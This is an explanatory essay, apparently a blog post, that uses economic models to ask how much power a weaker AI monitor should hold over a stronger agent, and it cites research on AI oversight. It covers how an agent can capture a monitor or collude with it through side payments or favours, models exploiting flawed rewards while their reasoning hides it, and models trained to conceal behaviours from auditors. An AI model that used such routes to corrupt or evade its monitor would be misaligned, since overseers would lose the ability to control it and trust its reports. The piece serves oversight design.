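- Limits: the manager chooses which forecasts the Analyst may make, for example by setting a maximum.
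- Reward-setting: the manager chooses how much reward each possible forecast earns.

AI developers already give monitors some power to approve actions and set rewards. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that approves or blocks each action of a coding agent. In a test, 1,053 paid participants stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a weaker judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes became the stronger model's reward.

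### What each power costs the company

Suppose the manager's bias is 0.1 and the Analyst's is 0.3. If the manager approves, every forecast is 0.3 too high and the company's loss is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. If the manager blocks, the company's average loss is slightly smaller, $1/12 \approx 0.083$. But the manager approves, because its own loss is $(0.3-0.1)^2 = 0.04$ if it approves and $1/12 + 0.1^2 \approx 0.093$ if it blocks.

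If the manager can set limits, the best choice is to cap the forecast at $1 + 2w - b = 0.9$. The Analyst still forecasts 0.3 too high whenever $\theta$ is below 0.6, and forecasts 0.9 otherwise. The company's average loss falls to about 0.063.

With reward-setting, the manager can correct every forecast. It deducts $2(b-w)a$ from the Analyst's reward, which is $0.4a$ here. The Analyst then maximises

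$$-(a-\theta-b)^2 - 2(b-w)a,$$

and the best forecast is $a = \theta + w$. The manager gets exactly what it wants, and the company loses $w^2 = 0.01$, however biased the Analyst was to begin with.

This power is harmful if the Analyst has no bias, because the manager will then use it to reward the Analyst for forecasting 0.1 too high. If the manager can only set limits, it imposes a minimum of 0.2, which distorts only the lowest forecasts, and if it can only approve or block, it approves.

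| Company's average loss | Analyst's bias is 0.3 | Analyst has no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.090 | 0 |
| Limits | 0.063 | 0.003 |
| Reward-setting | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The company's choice therefore depends on $p$, the chance that the Analyst is biased. Its expected loss is $0.09p$ under approval, about $0.0027 + 0.0607p$ under limits, and 0.01 under reward-setting. Approval is best if $p$ is below about 9%, limits between 9% and 12%, and reward-setting above 12%.

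A more biased manager should have less power. If the chance of a biased Analyst is fixed at 5%, then under Bergemann and colleagues' formulas, reward-setting is best until the manager's bias reaches about 0.058, limits are best from there until about 0.083, and approval is best after that. This fits what legal scholars call the ally principle, that people should delegate more to those who share their preferences, but Gersen and Vermeule argue in *Delegating to Enemies* (2012) that the principle fails in many historical cases.

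### Capture as a growing bias

Bergemann and colleagues treat the manager's bias as fixed. Their model could be extended by treating capture as a lasting rise in $w$ that the Analyst causes, though this is an inference from the model and not one of their results.

Suppose the manager comes to share the Analyst's bias of 0.3. Under reward-setting, the company's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.09. Under limits, it rises from 0.063 to 0.09, because the manager no longer sets a maximum. Under approval, it stays at 0.09, since the manager was already approving the forecasts.

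The company would probably notice the difference most after replacing the Analyst with an unbiased one. A captured manager that could only approve forecasts would let the new Analyst forecast correctly, and the company would lose nothing. If the manager could set limits, it would impose a minimum of 0.6, and the company would lose 0.072. If it could set rewards, it would train the new Analyst to be as biased as the old one, and the company would again lose 0.09.

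However, approval is no harder to capture. A manager with no bias would block the original Analyst, and the Analyst would lose about 0.173. A bias of just over 0.011 is enough to make the manager approve. So the Analyst has a strong reason to influence the manager and needs to shift its bias only slightly, but the company loses only 0.007 more if the Analyst succeeds.

A manager can also share the Analyst's bias even if the Analyst hasn't influenced it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, but the Llama model was more accurate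 on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own provider.

These studies measure errors about facts, not preferences over outcomes, but a shared error can have the same effect on rewards as a shared preference. Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. By the standard formula for correlated errors, even an unlimited number of such judges would provide less information than five independent ones.

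### A menu that makes honesty the best choice

The company can do better than all three arrangements by letting the manager choose rewards only from a fixed menu. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu with one reward schedule for each bias the Analyst might have. A manager who chooses the schedule for bias $\hat b$ in effect reports that the Analyst's bias is $\hat b$.

For forecasts between 0 and 1, the schedule pays

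$$r_{\hat b}(a) = -2\hat b a.$$

This part cancels a bias of $\hat b$, so the Analyst behaves as if its bias were $b - \hat b$. If the manager reports truthfully, the Analyst forecasts $\theta$ and the company loses nothing.

With these rewards alone, a manager with a bias of 0.1 would report 0.2 instead of 0.3, which would leave the Analyst with exactly the bias the manager wants. To prevent this, the menu also allows two extreme forecasts far outside the scale, $\bar a$ and $1 - \bar a$, and forbids all others. With $\bar a = 1.8$, the extremes are 1.8 and −0.8. The schedule pays

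$$r_{\hat b}(\bar a) = (\bar a - 1)^2 - 2\bar a\hat b$$

for the high extreme, and has a matching reward for the low one. These rewards make the Analyst's gain from forecasting $\bar a$ instead of 1 equal to

$$2(\bar a - 1)\big(\theta + b - \hat b - 1\big).$$

If the manager reports the bias truthfully, this is negative whenever $\theta$ is below 1, so the Analyst does not choose the extreme. If the manager understates the bias by 0.1, it is positive when $\theta$ is above 0.9, and the Analyst then forecasts 1.8, which is far too high even for the manager. If the manager overstates the bias, the Analyst forecasts −0.8 when $\theta$ is low.

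The company does not need to know the manager's bias to design this menu, only a limit $\bar w$ on how large it could be in either direction. Bergemann and colleagues prove that truth is the manager's only best choice if

$$\bar a > 1 + \bar w + \sqrt{\bar w^2 + 2\bar w}.$$

To work for biases up to 0.1, the high extreme has to be above about 1.56. An extreme of 1.8 works for biases up to about 0.178. Within that limit, the ally principle no longer matters, because a manager with a bias of 0.15, for example, produces the same forecasts as an unbiased one.

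Economists have studied similar restrictions on human intermediaries. In *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2025), a principal deals with an agent through a delegate and can only restrict which menus of contracts the delegate offers. When the delegate is a purchasing department that likes to overspend, the best restriction is often a spending cap with full freedom below it. Thereze and Vaidya set collusion aside because their principal can observe the contracts that the delegate and agent sign. Bergemann and colleagues leave mechanisms that deter collusion to future work.

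### What happens if the Analyst can pay the manager

The menu punishes the manager for lying, but a large enough side payment can make up for the punishment. Although the model has no side payments, we can use its formulas to calculate how large one would have to be. Suppose the Analyst's bias is 0.3, the manager's is 0.1, the high extreme is 1.8, and the manager reports a bias of 0.2.

In 90% of cases, the Analyst forecasts $\theta + 0.1$, exactly what the manager wants. In the other 10%, it forecasts 1.8, and the manager's average loss in those cases is about 0.563. The manager's overall loss is therefore about 0.056, compared with 0.01 if it tells the truth.

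| | Manager reports 0.3 (true) | Manager reports 0.2 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's loss | 0.010 | 0.056 |
| Company's loss | 0 | 0.081 |
| Analyst's reward minus its loss | −0.390 | −0.272 |

The manager loses about 0.046 by lying, so any side payment worth more than that to the manager makes lying worthwhile. The Analyst gains about 0.118 from the lie, so it can make such a payment and still benefit if favours pass between them without loss. In that case, Laffont and Tirole's collusion-proof condition, $r \ge kD$, fails because the manager's gain from telling the truth, $r = 0.046$, is less than the Analyst's stake, $D = 0.118$.

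The company can close this gap at no cost. Much of the Analyst's gain comes from a smaller deduction on every forecast, not from better forecasts by its own standards. If the company adds $\hat b$ to every reward on the schedule for bias $\hat b$, a forecast of ½ earns zero on every schedule. This does not change which forecast the Analyst prefers on any schedule, or how the manager ranks the schedules, but it reduces the Analyst's gain from the lie to about 0.018. More generally, if the manager's bias is 0.1 and it understates the Analyst's by $\delta$, the lie costs the manager more than it benefits the Analyst by

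$$0.28\delta + 0.1\delta^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}\delta^3,$$

which is positive for every understatement up to 1. Overstating the Analyst's bias is even less profitable for the pair.

This repair fails if the Analyst can do the manager a free favour worth more than 0.046, such as filing a high satisfaction score, because even a gain of 0.018 then makes the lie worthwhile. Adding different constants to the schedules cannot remove the gain for every possible Analyst. Constants that remove the incentive for an Analyst with a bias of 0.2 to claim a bias of 0.3 also strengthen the incentive for an Analyst with a bias of 0.3 to claim 0.2. The company would have to block the favour itself.

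### A monitor that misreads the agent

The menu also depends on the manager knowing the Analyst's bias exactly. If the manager mistakes a bias of 0.3 for 0.2, the company loses 0.081, the same as if the manager had lied. Mistakes do less harm when the manager sets rewards freely. If the manager's own bias is 0.1 and its readings are 0.1 too high as often as they are 0.1 too low, the company loses an average of $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$ when the manager sets rewards freely, but 0.081 under the menu. With that manager, the menu is better only if the typical misreading is below about 0.015.

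AI monitors are far less precise than that. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a monitor might learn the agent's bias from its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on flawed rewards, such as a reward for exceeding a word limit stated in the prompt. A monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited the flaw. Some models wrote up to three times the permitted length while reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit.

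Yan and Hewitt improved detection by asking another language model to describe what the reward favoured, based on samples of training outputs, and adding that description to the prompts during training. This raised their two measures of how well a monitor could detect reward exploitation by an average of 42 and 24 percentage points. But better detection still does not measure how strongly a model is biased.

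Questioning a model directly also often fails. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, that it had been trained not to admit. Allowed ten guesses per run, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best additional tool. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might do better.

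### Whether the company can afford the threat

The extreme forecasts have to be bad enough to deter the manager, but the company also loses if the Analyst chooses one. When the high extreme goes from 1.8 to 3, the manager's loss from understating the bias by 0.1 rises from 0.046 to about 0.37, and the company's loss from an honest mistake of the same size rises from 0.081 to about 0.43.

The Analyst may also choose an extreme by accident. When $\theta = 0.95$ and the manager has told the truth, forecasting 1.8 leaves the Analyst only about 0.08 worse off than forecasting correctly. In the model, the Analyst always chooses the better option, but a trained policy may not reliably distinguish two options so close in value.

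A forecast of 1.8 on a scale that ends at 1 is easy to spot, and the company could ignore it. But if the manager cares only about forecasts that the company uses, it would then face no penalty for lying. The company could instead discard the forecast and deduct points from the manager's own training reward, although in the model the company cannot reward the manager directly. For an agent that controls a production database, the equivalent of an extreme forecast might be a destructive command, and few companies would allow one just to keep a monitor honest. Anthropic's classifier is instead supposed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, whatever the agent's reasons.

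The limit on the manager's bias also has to hold over time. The economist Lynne Kiesling, writing on Knowledge Problem, points out that the model is static and the designer's beliefs are fixed, and she argues for systems that keep correcting themselves. Agarwal and colleagues' controller moved toward this by changing an auditor's rewards during training, but the menu has no such feedback. If capture raises the manager's bias from 0.1 to 0.3 while the high extreme stays at 1.8, the manager does best by understating the Analyst's bias by about 0.11. The company then loses about 0.092, slightly more than if it had let the captured manager set rewards freely. An extreme above 2.13 would have prevented this, so the company has to plan for how biased the manager might become, not just how biased it is at the start.

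A company that cannot set such a limit could restrict how many cases the manager affects. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a similar choice for an AI that advises on medical treatment and may be helpful or hostile. In one example, a quarter of patients need treatment, and the designer gives the AI only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the rest. A hostile AI can then cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients, but the good a helpful AI can do is similarly small.

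The company could similarly let the manager set rewards on a tenth of the Analyst's jobs. If those rewards changed the Analyst's forecasts only on those jobs, a captured manager that pushed an unbiased Analyst's forecasts up by 0.3 would raise the company's average loss per job by 0.009 instead of 0.09. But what a model learns on some jobs can change how it behaves on others, so the company would also have to check the Analyst's forecasts on jobs where the manager didn't set rewards.
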